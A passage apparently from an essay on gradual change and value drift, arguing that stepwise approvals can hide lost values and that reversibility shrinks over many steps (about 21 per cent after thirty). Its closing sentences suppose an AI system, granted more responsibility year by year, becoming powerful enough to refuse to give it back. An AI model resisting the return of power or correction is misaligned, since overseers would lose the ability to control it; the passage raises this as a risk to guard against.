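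That low score might reflect a fault in either of them. The woman who set out may be mistaken, like the Americans of 1800 whom Yudkowsky imagined recoiling from the America of 2000. Or she may have lost something along the way that she was right to value. The record of approvals would look the same in both cases.

People could improve the record by sometimes comparing their world with the world of thirty years earlier, not only with last year's. This comparison would be better if some communities had stayed behind at each stage, so that people could visit and talk to those who had chosen not to move on. The visitors would at least find out whether they still knew what they had given up.

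They would also need to check whether they could reverse the whole series of steps. If each step independently has a 95 per cent chance of being reversible, and people can return only if all of them are, the chance of being able to return after thirty steps is about 21 per cent. One step may also differ from the rest. People can give AI systems a little more responsibility each year and take it back when something goes wrong, but at some point a system may become powerful enough to refuse to give it back. The step that gives it that power could look as small as the earlier ones, and people might approve it for the same good reasons.
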